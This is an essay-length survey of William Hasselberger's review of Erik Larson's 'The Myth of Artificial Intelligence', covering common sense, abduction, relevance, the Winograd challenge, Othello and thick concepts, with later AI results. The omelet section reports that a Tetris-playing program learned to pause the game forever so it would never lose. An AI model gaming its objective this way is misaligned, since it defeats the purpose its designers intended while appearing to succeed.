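# William Hasselberger's "Can Machines Have Common Sense?"

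## The essay and its quarrel with Erik Larson

*Can Machines Have Common Sense?* is a review essay by the philosopher William Hasselberger in the Summer 2021 issue of the American journal The New Atlantis. It reviews *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Erik J. Larson, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur. Larson argues that no existing method leads to human-level AI, meaning a machine with the flexibility and range of the human mind. Hasselberger agrees but finds that Larson's critique "is not radical enough". Larson thinks machines lack a certain kind of logical inference, while Hasselberger thinks most of what they lack is common sense, which he does not consider a matter of logic. By common sense he means the ability to tell what is relevant and what matters in a changing situation, drawing on unspoken knowledge and bodily skill.

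Hasselberger is an associate professor at the Catholic University of Portugal and directs its Digital Ethics Laboratory, which studies how new technologies affect society. He had already published papers on practical skill in ethics and on why algorithms should not replace moral judgment, and both interests show in the essay. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT, when OpenAI's 2020 large language model, GPT-3, was new. Developers train such a model on text to predict what comes next, then usually train it further to converse and carry out tasks.

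### From Dartmouth to deep learning

In 1955 a group of researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on a new field, artificial intelligence. They conjectured that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Hasselberger finds two ideas in the field's beginnings: that rules or procedures can capture all of human intelligence, and that truly intelligent machines are inevitable. The second idea comes from what members of the group said later, not from the lines he quotes from the proposal. Herbert Simon predicted machines that could do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

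Both ideas rest on the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is the processing of information by algorithms. On this view, the brain is the hardware and the mind is the software. A person takes in information through the senses, builds a model of the world, calculates which action would best serve a goal, and acts. Hasselberger traces this view to Thomas Hobbes, who in the seventeenth century called reasoning a kind of adding and subtracting. He suspects that people picture the mind as whatever machine is newest. He also agrees with Larson that equating a mind with a computer is philosophy rather than science. That is fair, though denying the equation is philosophy too. Hasselberger argues that the theory leaves too much out, but he does not try to refute it outright.

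Engineers first followed the Dartmouth plan literally. In classical AI, dominant from the 1960s to the early 2000s, human experts wrote rules and the program worked out what followed from them. This worked well for proving theorems but badly for most other things. In deep learning, engineers instead give a many-layered artificial neural network a task and a large amount of data. The training program compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network has learned patterns that nobody stated.

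Larson and Hasselberger both hold that classical AI relies on deduction, which draws what strictly follows from given premises, and that deep learning relies on induction, which generalises from cases. Larson's argument depends on this matching because he then claims that human intelligence rests on something else.

### Stuart Russell and the pursuit of objectives

Larson argues that computer scientists shrink intelligence to fit their machines, and his example is Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Russell defines intelligence as the efficient pursuit of objectives, in which an agent turns a stream of perceptions into a stream of actions to achieve some end. Larson jokes that this definition covers both Einstein and a daisy turning toward the sun. Hasselberger adds that it ignores how people find, question and commit to their objectives, and how they judge some of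 them to be trivial or irrational. He also argues that it cannot account for things people do for their own sake, such as writing poetry or forming a friendship.

Hasselberger quotes Russell only through Larson, and Russell's position in his own book, *Human Compatible* (2019), is more complicated. He does hold the definition, and the daisy is not a problem for him, since his own account of intelligence starts with a bacterium swimming toward food. But he criticises what engineers have built on the definition. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. If they state the objective badly, a more capable machine does more damage, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Russell proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour.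 Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off. Russell also lists language and common sense among the breakthroughs still to come, which puts him fairly close to Larson.

Russell had himself criticized building machines with fixed objectives two years earlier, but the criticism still applies to his definition of intelligence. He moves the objectives from the machine to people, whom he still describes as having preferences about how the future goes, though he knows that these preferences change and that people are often unsure of them. In his definition, intelligence begins once there is an objective, while for Hasselberger deciding that something is not worth wanting is already an exercise of intelligence, perhaps the most important one. Russell could answer that someone who enjoys an aimless friendship simply prefers a life with such friendships in it.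 But that reply stretches "objective" to cover anything anybody values, and a definition that broad explains little about how Einstein differs from the daisy.

### Larson's case: the missing inference

Larson first criticizes what he calls the "AI myth", the belief that human-level AI is inevitable and that researchers are already on the path to it. He calls human-level AI a scientific unknown, not an impossibility, and says it is out of reach without fundamental breakthroughs. He says the myth rests on an "intelligence error", which reduces human intelligence to calculation and problem-solving. He also thinks the myth is bad for science, because it draws money into giant data projects, such as the European Union's Human Brain Project, and away from scientists who come up with new ideas.

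On his account, the reduction leaves out abduction, which is guessing the hypothesis that would best explain something. He takes the idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea" (quoted in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, 2026). Peirce illustrated it with a bag of beans. If I know that all the beans in the bag are white and I take a handful from it, I can conclude by deduction that the handful is white. If I don't know what is in the bag, but take a handful and see that it is white, I can conclude by induction that the rest are white too. If I know that the bag holds only white beans and I find some white beans on the table, I can guess by abduction that they came from the bag. That guess can easily be wrong, since white beans come from other places too, but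 it offers an explanation of how they got there.

Larson's grander example is Copernicus. Astronomers of his time used Ptolemy's model, in which the heavenly bodies moved in circles around the Earth. Plenty of data supported the model, and astronomers made complicated additions to it to account for the data that did not fit. Deduction from Ptolemy's rules would only have produced more predictions of the same kind, and induction from tables of planetary positions might have improved the fit. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, which changed what the same observations meant. In his model, a planet seems to move backward in the sky because the Earth is overtaking it or being overtaken by it. He had little evidence for this at first, as Kepler's ellipses and Galileo's telescope observations came later.

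The other example is a detective story, Edgar Allan Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue". Two people have been murdered in a house. One body is stuffed up the chimney, money lies in plain view, and witnesses heard a voice in what they took for a foreign language. No rule leads from these facts to a culprit, so deduction doesn't help. Induction misleads, because nearly every killer in the police files is human, and generalising from past cases leads the police to look for a man. The detective, Dupin, looks for a killer that would make all the odd details unsurprising, one with great strength, no interest in money and a voice without words. He correctly guesses that it was an orangutan.

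Larson extends abduction well beyond geniuses and detectives. He holds that it "sits at the center of all intelligence", and that people do it when they follow a story, take part in a conversation, or even see an azalea as an azalea. The Critic's *The limits of logic* (2022) quotes him as writing that nobody "has the slightest clue" how to begin programming it, and that no one is even working on it.

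That last claim was too strong when he made it. Broad (2021) pointed out the same summer, in *Ghosts in the machine*, that part of the AI community is concerned with abduction. There are now dedicated tests of it, such as Elenchos, which Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) introduced in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* to test whether language models can infer the hidden hypotheses behind observed behaviour.

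A review of Larson's book from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, reduces his argument to two premises: human-level intelligence requires abduction, and no one knows how to program abduction. The conclusion is that computers do not have human-level intelligence. The reviewer objects that philosophers disagree about what abduction is, and that Larson uses the word as a catch-all for human cleverness. The reviewer also says Larson never shows that abduction is impossible to program, so the book's subtitle should say that computers don't think the way we do, not that they can't.

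A further problem, more important for later developments, is that training a machine differs from programming it. Neural networks recognise faces even though nobody ever wrote down rules good enough to do so. A machine might likewise be capable of abduction even if no one knows how to program it. Larson anticipated this reply. As The Critic reports, he calls it a "profound mistake" to hope that combining enough deduction and induction will produce abduction. Later results can test this claim because it predicts what present methods will fail to produce.

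### Hasselberger's objection

Hasselberger grants that abduction is an important part of common sense but doubts that it is the core. He reasons that abduction is a form of inference, and inference has a goal. Dupin wants to find the murderer, and a listener wants the right reading of an ambiguous sentence. In such cases one can say beforehand what would count as success, and a programmer could at least imagine training an algorithm to achieve it, even if the AI of 2021 was far from doing so. But people also write journals, read novels, start friendships, play pretend with their children, and have conversations whose aims emerge only as they talk. A machine that had mastered abduction would still have only the part of intelligence that pursues goals defined in advance. For the rest, Hasselberger thinks, it would need to grasp why things matter to a living being, which people do through concepts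 like love and betrayal.

The weak step in Hasselberger's objection is the move from inference to definable goals. By his summary, Larson counts spotting interesting problems as abduction, and nobody can specify in advance what an interesting problem will look like. Nobody had set Copernicus the task of putting the Sun at the center, either. Either abduction is wider than the objection allows or Larson uses the word too loosely. The second seems likelier to me, and in that case the objection holds only against abduction in the narrow sense, the kind of inference a detective makes.

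The target of training also differs from the aim of an activity, though the two are easily confused. A language model is trained to predict text, but it may produce a rambling chat that has no aim. So the fact that people do something for its own sake does not by itself show that a machine can't be trained to do it. To reach his conclusion, Hasselberger needs his further point about mattering.

### Machine proofs and machine explanations

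The strongest evidence against Larson's forecast comes from mathematics and computer science. One case is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition has the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results assumed, says that no algorithm can push the exponent below some fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. The algorithm also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the result on 16 October 2026, writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.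 The result has a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. In November, for example, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis working with internal Claude models. OpenAI released results on 372 problems in October, and most were general proofs rather than counterexamples, which a machine might find by checking case after case. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted only 78 counterexamples among them, about a fifth.

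This resembles abduction in some ways but not in others. A finished proof is deduction, and Hasselberger lists mathematical proof under that heading. But to find a proof, the mathematician has to guess which construction or intermediate claim is worth trying, because infinitely many valid steps lead nowhere. Larson's description of abduction, "we guess, out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities", fits this search very well. However, someone who proves a theorem is not explaining an observation, and Peirce classed proofs that need an ingenious new construction as a special kind of deduction, which he called theorematic. The models also worked on problems that people had already posed, with a clear standard for when they were done, which is help that Copernicus did not have.

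The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and he called those solutions "deeply creative" in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the OpenAI release on the blog Proofs and Prompts. The model borrowed a human idea, but it also found two places where the idea would work. Copernicus had a predecessor too, since Aristarchus had put the Sun at the centre in antiquity. I think present methods can now make the kind of guess Larson thought was beyond them, at least when the question is precise.

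Some philosophers would not call this guessing. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only appear to perform abduction. A person who sees smoke infers fire because she knows that fire causes smoke. A model often produces "fire" after "smoke" because the words occur together in its training text. They think models can supply hypotheses but cannot check them unless engineers attach other tools, and that the appearance of reasoning may break down on truly novel problems. This forecast has done badly, because models have solved open problems whose solutions were in no training text, and Lean does the checking. Their deeper claim is that learned association is not inference, however good the output. No result could refute that claim, so it cannot be used to predict what machines will be unable to do.

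Explaining data is closer to what Copernicus and Dupin did, and machines look weaker at it. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) took mechanisms from published papers in 14 scientific fields and used them to generate results on real datasets. They replaced the original terms so that an AI agent could not simply remember the paper. The agent studied part of the data and wrote an explanation in its own words. Because a good explanation should yield correct predictions, a separate language model then read only that explanation and predicted whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same between pairs of conditions the agent had not seen.

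| What the second model read | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The true mechanism, described in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| The best agent's explanation | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| An explanation that did not match the task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The best agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model. Its explanations clearly captured some of the truth, but they were still far from it. They beat mismatched explanations by a wide margin on the easy tasks and by a smaller one on the hard tasks, which Xie and colleagues chose because simple one-factor trends in the data are misleading there. Scores rose by ten points when the researchers gave the agents ready-made summaries of the patterns in the data, so part of the difficulty was noticing the relevant evidence. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because agents sometimes returned no valid answer,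 which counted the same as an empty one, and because no human scientists attempted the tasks, so there is no human score for comparison.

This result is mixed for Larson, since systems built by the methods he dismissed do form explanations, though often poor ones. It is about what Hasselberger would expect. Xie and colleagues could score abduction as a percentage because an explanation of data has a standard of success, and developers can train systems to raise such a score. He would question whether reading a novel could be scored this way.

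## The coffee mug and the wet raincoat: telling what is relevant

Hasselberger's own account of common sense starts with the worn coffee mug next to his laptop. A deep-learning program can label a photo of it "coffee cup", but he doesn't think the program knows what a coffee cup is the way people do. He illustrates the difference by listing things he knows about the mug. It will break if he drops it from the window but not if he drops it on the carpet. It holds enough coffee to satisfy him, but not so much that the last of it goes cold. It works for tea and cocoa but not for champagne. It would hold a handful of AAA batteries, and his wife would not appreciate it as a birthday present. It weighs less than Saturn, it cannot be sad, and it had nothing to do with the French Revolution.

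Hasselberger could list such facts indefinitely, and he had never thought of most of them until he wrote his essay for The New Atlantis. So he knew them tacitly. He had not stored them as a list of thoughts, but he could have drawn on any of them if a situation had required it.

Hasselberger takes from Larson's book a remark by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, that the number of facts people know is "in a certain very pregnant sense, infinite". Bar-Hillel wrote this in 1960 while discussing the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that this pen is a child's playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to try to solve the problem by giving the machine an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Engineers later tried something like this in Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984. People eventually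 wrote millions of commonsense facts and rules for a computer by hand.

Hasselberger considers such a database extremely difficult to build, but his main objection would apply even to a finished one. Suppose a gust of wind blows through his open window and ruffles the papers on his desk. Now nothing on his list matters, and the only important fact about the mug is that it can serve as a paperweight. Using the crumbs on the table as paperweights never occurs to him, so he doesn't have to reject the idea. He finds three abilities in this event: noticing what matters as the situation changes, ignoring what doesn't, and drawing on an endless background of knowledge and bodily skill to respond.

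Irrelevant facts, like the crumbs, are the hard part for a database. If a program has to examine every fact to find out whether it is relevant, the papers will have blown onto the floor before it finishes. Programmers could add rules for skipping facts, but those rules would need exceptions, since a mug's weight is irrelevant to drinking from it but crucial to holding down papers in the wind. Adding facts makes the problem worse because the program has more to search through. AI researchers have long called a version of this difficulty the frame problem. Hasselberger doesn't lay out the argument in these steps, but it is the best support for his claim that the problem is more fundamental than the number of facts.

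Hasselberger says little about the body in this essay. He mentions bodily skill here and says later that human concepts grow out of our physical, emotional and biological nature, but he never argues that a machine would need a body to have common sense. He gives the body a larger role in his academic papers on practical skill. He could have used the mug to say more about it here, since someone who has picked up the same mug every morning for years doesn't need to look up whether it is heavy enough to hold down paper.

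The database argument is strong against classical AI but much weaker against deep learning, the essay's main target. Choi (2022), a computer scientist who led a research project on common sense, agreed in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* that AI was brittle without it and that hand-written logic could not supply it. Her example is a drawing of two monsters running down a tunnel. People immediately see one chasing the other, and they see anger in one face and fear in the other, although the faces are identical. They don't first rule out that the monsters are running backward or standing on one foot. Such possibilities, which take some effort even to think of, are her equivalent of the crumbs. Choi proposes that machines should also produce such inferences directly, in ordinary language, instead of scoring every option on a list. Language models already write one word at a time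 without listing all the sentences they could have written.

Hasselberger's description of tacit knowledge fits such a model surprisingly well. Nobody gave it a list of facts about mugs, but it can produce them endlessly when a question calls for them. But it has not had to notice the wind, because anyone who describes the loose papers, open window and mug to a chatbot has already picked out the few things in the room that matter. Hasselberger would have had to do that himself, probably while thinking about something else.

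### The raincoat in the bathtub

People also judge relevance when they understand a sentence. Hasselberger borrows an example from the philosopher John Haugeland: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could be the raincoat or the bathtub, and a program that chose the nearest noun would choose the bathtub. Most people don't notice the ambiguity. They know that someone might leave a wet raincoat in a bathtub to drip, and that nobody puts a dry raincoat in a bathtub because the bathtub is wet. The sentence states none of this, so the reader has to supply it. Larson would call the reader's quick guess abduction. Hasselberger writes that such a sentence is "a real problem" for AI.

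By then, researchers had spent a decade testing machines on sentences like it. The pattern came from an example the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave in the early 1970s. City councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence, and changing that one verb changes who "they" are. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which he developed with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They offered it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, or because it is too small. The two versions share nearly all their words, so a program should need to know something about trophies and suitcases, not just which words tend to occur together. Haugeland's sentence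 isn't part of such a pair, but understanding it takes the same kind of knowledge.

At first the test looked as hard as its designers had hoped. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% of the questions right, not far above chance. In early 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 got about 71% on the standard set of 273 questions. Later that year Keisuke Sakaguchi, Choi and two colleagues collected about 44,000 new problems of the same kind, and a language model trained on them answered 90% of the original set correctly. By 2022 Davis and Morgenstern had co-written a paper with other researchers titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. So when Hasselberger called the raincoat sentence a real problem in 2021, deep learning had already mostly solved problems of that type.

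The models may have beaten the test because they had learned a good deal about suitcases and raincoats, or because it had never required as much of that knowledge as people thought. Sakaguchi and his colleagues suspected that stray patterns in the wording were helping the models. When they removed the problems whose answers these patterns revealed, the best model's score fell to 79%, compared with 94% for people. Later models closed most of that gap too, which makes the first explanation more plausible than it was in 2019. Still, a Winograd sentence names both candidates, and its author has made sure that one fact decides between them. A model has to know that fact, but picking it out from a thousand others is much easier here than it was at the desk.

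### The cook in the burning house

In *Where lies the grail?* (2023), Hasselberger and Lott, a philosopher at Boston College, say that a machine has human-level practical intelligence if it can do the same sort of intelligent things that people do, however it works inside and whatever it is made of. By that standard, a language model's success with the raincoat would count even if the model relied only on statistics. Their argument therefore depends on describing correctly what people do, and their main example is making an omelet.

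Someone who makes an omelet intelligently knows what she is doing, can tell how it is going, and chooses means that are sensible as well as effective. Selling a wedding ring would raise the money for eggs, but in normal circumstances it would be a foolish way to get breakfast. She also knows why she is making the omelet, both in general and on this particular morning. Hasselberger and Lott imagine one cook who makes omelet after omelet and sets them aside with no idea what omelets are for, and another who knows that omelets are tasty and nutritious but keeps cooking while the fire alarm sounds and the house burns down. Nobody would call the second cook's behavior intelligent, even if the omelet were excellent.

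This cook is capable of *efficient task-completion*, which means bringing about the result that counts as success in a narrowly defined activity. He lacks *intelligent engagement*, which means deciding appropriately when, where, how and why to do something, given the situation and everything else one might be doing. Game-playing programs make the difference easy to see. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays chess and Go better than any human, would keep playing even if its data center were on fire. Another program, trained to play the video game Tetris, learned to pause the game so that it would never lose.

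Intelligent engagement also covers activities where what counts as success is unclear at the start. A person who wants to host a good party has to work out what a good party would be for these guests, and the choices she makes are part of the party, not just steps toward it. This expands on the earlier objection to Larson that many human activities have no goal anyone could define in advance. A person can still do them well or badly, because working out the goal is part of doing them.

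To engage intelligently, a person needs what Hasselberger and Lott call *holistic practical awareness*, the ability to pick out whatever bears on a good decision here and now. In the mug example, everything relevant was in the room. But people also do things that take months or years, such as raising a child, saving for retirement or coping with a death. Someone who sees that this is a good afternoon for a walk with her grandmother is responding to the weather, the park, their friendship and the other things she could be doing. She usually sees it without working through these considerations.

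On this account, common sense includes judgments about what is worth doing as well as knowledge of how the world works. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes it as a grasp of everyday physics and psychology, which lets people predict what will happen if they do one thing or another. But the cook in the burning house might predict the fire's spread perfectly and still misjudge how much the fire matters compared with an omelet. Hasselberger and Lott quote the poet Coleridge's remark that "Common sense in an uncommon degree is what the world calls wisdom," and conclude that common sense does not differ in kind from practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for good judgment about how to act and live.

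Hasselberger leaves open whether a machine could have this kind of judgment. He doesn't know whether programming or training could produce it, or whether it would require emotions, consciousness or a body. He also wonders whether a care robot could be wise about looking after someone at home but helpless everywhere else, and whether anyone should try to build wise machines.

The argument's weakness is that its clearest examples are the easiest for newer machines. AlphaZero can't respond to a fire because its only input is the game. But if someone asks a chatbot how long to cook an omelet and mentions that the kitchen is on fire, it will very likely tell them to get out, because the text it was trained on is full of people who put their safety first. Hasselberger and Lott would reply that a large collection of skills, which they compare to a Swiss Army knife, is not enough without the judgment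 to use the right one at the right moment. That demand is reasonable, and a researcher could test it by giving an AI agent a long job, putting something more important in its way, and seeing whether it stops without anyone pointing the problem out. And if common sense shades into wisdom, it comes in degrees, so a machine could have a fair amount of it and still have less than a sensible adult.

### Easy questions and closed freeways

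Most tests of simple abilities don't set up anything like that. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. They arranged the questions in families of four close variants, each built from a starting question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the questions harder for machines than a random sample of easy ones. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time if its errors are independent.

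Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. One picture question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them, and several models fail to give the correct answer, four. This has little to do with relevance, because the question directs attention to the mugs and the steam. Only 16 of the 544 questions come under commonsense and physical reasoning, and they cover Shanahan's everyday physics, such as gravity and whether objects still exist when they are out of sight. A model could get them all right and still resemble the cook in the burning house. But a machine that misses steam may also miss smoke, so the visual errors do matter for any machine that has to notice things for itself.

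Driverless cars constantly have to tell what is relevant. Hasselberger and Lott use them to explain what engineers call the long tail, the enormous range of situations that are each unlikely but that a car will sooner or later meet. One example is a police cordon where people direct traffic by hand. Three years later, cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had trouble in very similar situations. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of them entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing similar incidents in May. Waymo replied that the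 construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and it temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

The same cars have a very good safety record. Waymo reports that they drove about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over that distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's figure for crashes causing any injury as 841 fewer. These are Waymo's own numbers, but an independent study also found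 that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. An earlier version of Waymo's comparison used human crash rates for surface streets, which would tell us little about freeways.

The good record and the freeway failures are consistent. Many human crashes happen because the driver is drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone, and a machine can avoid all of that without understanding what a roadblock is for. Responding correctly to the patrol vehicles required a different ability. Drivers are normally free to pass slow vehicles, but that day the patrol vehicles' slow speed meant that everyone should stay behind them. As with the mug in the wind, the situation had changed which fact about a familiar object mattered. The video doesn't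 show whether Waymo's software mistook the patrol vehicles for ordinary traffic or identified them correctly but had no suitable response. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and a fair comparison would need to count how often.

Hasselberger and Lott say that the long tail supports their view but that their claim is more fundamental. Keeping out of a construction zone is part of driving well, so a car that enters one has failed at its task. Engineers may be able to correct that with more data or better software. Intelligent engagement would involve judging the trip itself. If a passenger who asked to go to a restaurant collapses in the back seat, a taxi driver heads for a hospital instead.

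## Othello: love, betrayal and caring about things

The taxi driver heads for the hospital because he cares whether his passenger lives. Hasselberger argues in The New Atlantis that people need this kind of caring even to follow a story, using Shakespeare's *Othello* as his example. Othello, a general, has married Desdemona. His ensign Iago, who resents him, persuades him that she is unfaithful, partly by planting her handkerchief in another man's room. Othello smothers her, learns the truth and kills himself.

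Someone could accurately record the events of Othello without knowing what jealousy is. The record would include a handkerchief changing hands and a woman's death, but no connection between them. To see the connection, a reader has to understand that Othello loves Desdemona, or thinks he does, that Iago is lying to torment him, and that Othello kills himself out of guilt and grief for something he can't replace. Without concepts such as love, jealousy and guilt, Hasselberger writes, people would find "just sequences of words and events". He thinks it is hopelessly naïve to treat the play as information that a program could extract the way it might from a weather report.

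Philosophers call concepts such as betrayal *thick* because they describe and evaluate at once. When we call an act a betrayal, we say that someone broke a trust and condemn her for it, whereas we use a thin concept such as "wrong" only to condemn. Hasselberger also calls thick concepts "anthropocentric", and he uses both terms so broadly that his list includes longing and grief, which involve strong feeling but no judgment of anyone. The broad usage hardly weakens his argument, because his point is that such concepts combine thought, feeling and value in ways that depend on having a human life.

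### From thick concepts to giving a damn

Researchers in affective computing train software to sort faces into categories such as happy, sad and angry. Hasselberger argues that nobody could learn what betrayal is in that way. One of his reasons is that people know from their own lives why betrayal matters. Someone whose friend has betrayed her can recognise other cases, but she also knows what the betrayal did to her, and Hasselberger doubts that anyone with no idea of this could fully learn the concept.

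People can also understand love or betrayal more or less deeply. A reader may wonder whether Othello really loves Desdemona or is only infatuated, and whether anyone could have the certainty about another person that he craves. Neither statistics about marriages nor Larson's abduction will settle these questions, because there is no hidden fact to guess. They have no final answers, but someone who returns to the play after twenty years of marriage may have more to say about them than she did at school.

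Hasselberger then turns to John Haugeland, the philosopher who wrote the raincoat sentence. He never numbers the steps of his argument, but they run roughly like this:

1. To understand *Othello*, or an ordinary conversation, one has to grasp thick concepts.
2. Grasping a thick concept takes more than sorting examples correctly. One has to know why it matters in a life and be able to understand it more deeply.
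3. Only a being that cares about things, including its own life, can know why anything matters.
4. In Haugeland's words, "computers don't give a damn."

If all four are true, computers don't understand *Othello*, or much of what people tell each other.

Nobody is likely to dispute that the play requires thick concepts. The extension to ordinary conversation comes from Haugeland, who in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) sees no difference in kind between everyday English and literature, outside a few narrow areas such as playing chess or booking flights. He is right about a good deal of talk. "My sister finally rang", for example, hints at a long family story. But people also ask where the station is or how to unblock a sink, and a listener can answer well without knowing much about love or guilt.

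The argument from depth is weaker than it looks. A question with no final answer can still have better and worse answers, which is why teachers can mark essays on *Othello*, and developers can train a model on those marks. However, a model doesn't return to the play changed by experience, as a person might after twenty years of marriage, because developers normally fix a network's weights before releasing it. A later version may read the play better, but only because the developers trained it again.

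Most people who follow *Macbeth* have never murdered anyone, so following *Othello* may not require having experienced betrayal. Hasselberger could answer that they have felt guilty about smaller things and can imagine the rest. This is a good answer, but it means that human readers can't show us whether someone who had never felt anything could follow the play, because all of them have had feelings.

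Philosophers had a related dispute long before language models. John McDowell argued in 1981 that someone with no feel for why people admire courage could memorise past examples of it but couldn't tell which new acts those people would call courageous. Language models are a difficult case for this view because they apply such words to newly invented stories quite well. But they aren't complete outsiders, because they learned the words from an enormous amount of writing by people who did care about such things.

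### The rat and the German translator

Haugeland himself uses stories to argue that caring and understanding are linked. In the 1979 paper he describes four ways that understanding a sentence depends on something larger. To make sense of what a person does, one has to attribute a whole set of beliefs and desires to her. To understand the raincoat sentence, one needs common sense. Sometimes one also has to picture a whole situation, as in his tale of a man who sees the moon in a well, tries to fish it out with a hook, falls on his back and is proud to see it in the sky again. Finally, the reader must have a self that matters to her, a dependence he calls *existential holism*.

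Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes on the paper, retells Haugeland's main example, which is about a friend with a pet white rat. A dog frightened the rat, and it climbed so high inside her trouser leg that she could have killed it by taking a step. She had to take her jeans down in public to free it, which she did "very sheepishly", and passers-by clapped. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to simple or stupid and others closer to bashful. Haugeland argues that a translator can choose correctly only by appreciating how embarrassing the moment was, and that this requires a sense of self that an awkward moment can damage.

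Anyone can check the choice of a German word, and a current language model should get it right. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, grants that today's models meet Haugeland's first three conditions and that there is no sign of a principled limit on what they can write. Either the model has a self that can feel embarrassed, or a translator can choose the right word without one. The second is much more likely, because the model's training text contains many embarrassing scenes and the words people use for them. So Haugeland was wrong about what it takes to translate the story, though he may still be right about understanding it.

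He was also more careful about machines than his famous line suggests. Lemelin quotes him as writing that "Machines (at present) lack any personality", so that nothing can matter to them. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) picks up on the words "at present" and suggests that people might one day make computers give a damn. Haugeland sets a stricter condition in *Having Thought*, the later book that reprints the paper. He says that no system can adequately model human understanding unless it has a sense of itself as "somebody" with a complete life of its own.

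### Interpreting, understanding and caring

Hasselberger conflates three claims: that machines interpret texts like *Othello* badly, that they don't understand them, and that they don't care about anything. In 2021 all three seemed true. He quotes Larson's verdict that the state of the art in machine reading comprehension is "pitiful" and then partly explains this by machines' lack of caring. But a machine could interpret a play well without caring about anything, and that now seems to be roughly what has happened.

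In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests that psychologists use on people. In one question, a colleague steals Michael's idea and is praised for it. Michael can argue with him, talk to their boss (the best answer), resent him in silence or steal an idea back. The models got 81% right on average, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. The researchers then had ChatGPT-4 write new questions. The old and new versions were about equally hard for the 467 people who took them.

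All six models are now out of date, so the result probably understates what current ones can do. But these are multiple-choice tests, and Hasselberger would call choosing among four responses to a stolen idea another kind of sorting. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to what he has in mind. The researchers had three models summarise unpublished short stories and asked the stories' writers to judge the summaries. All three models, including GPT-4, got facts about the story wrong in more than half of their summaries and struggled with difficult subtext. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so we can infer little about them from those scores. The method is still good, because a model can't rely on centuries of criticism when the story is unpublished.

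"Pitiful" no longer fairly describes machine reading. Defenders of Hasselberger's argument should drop the prediction that machines will interpret badly because they don't care, and defend the claim about understanding instead.

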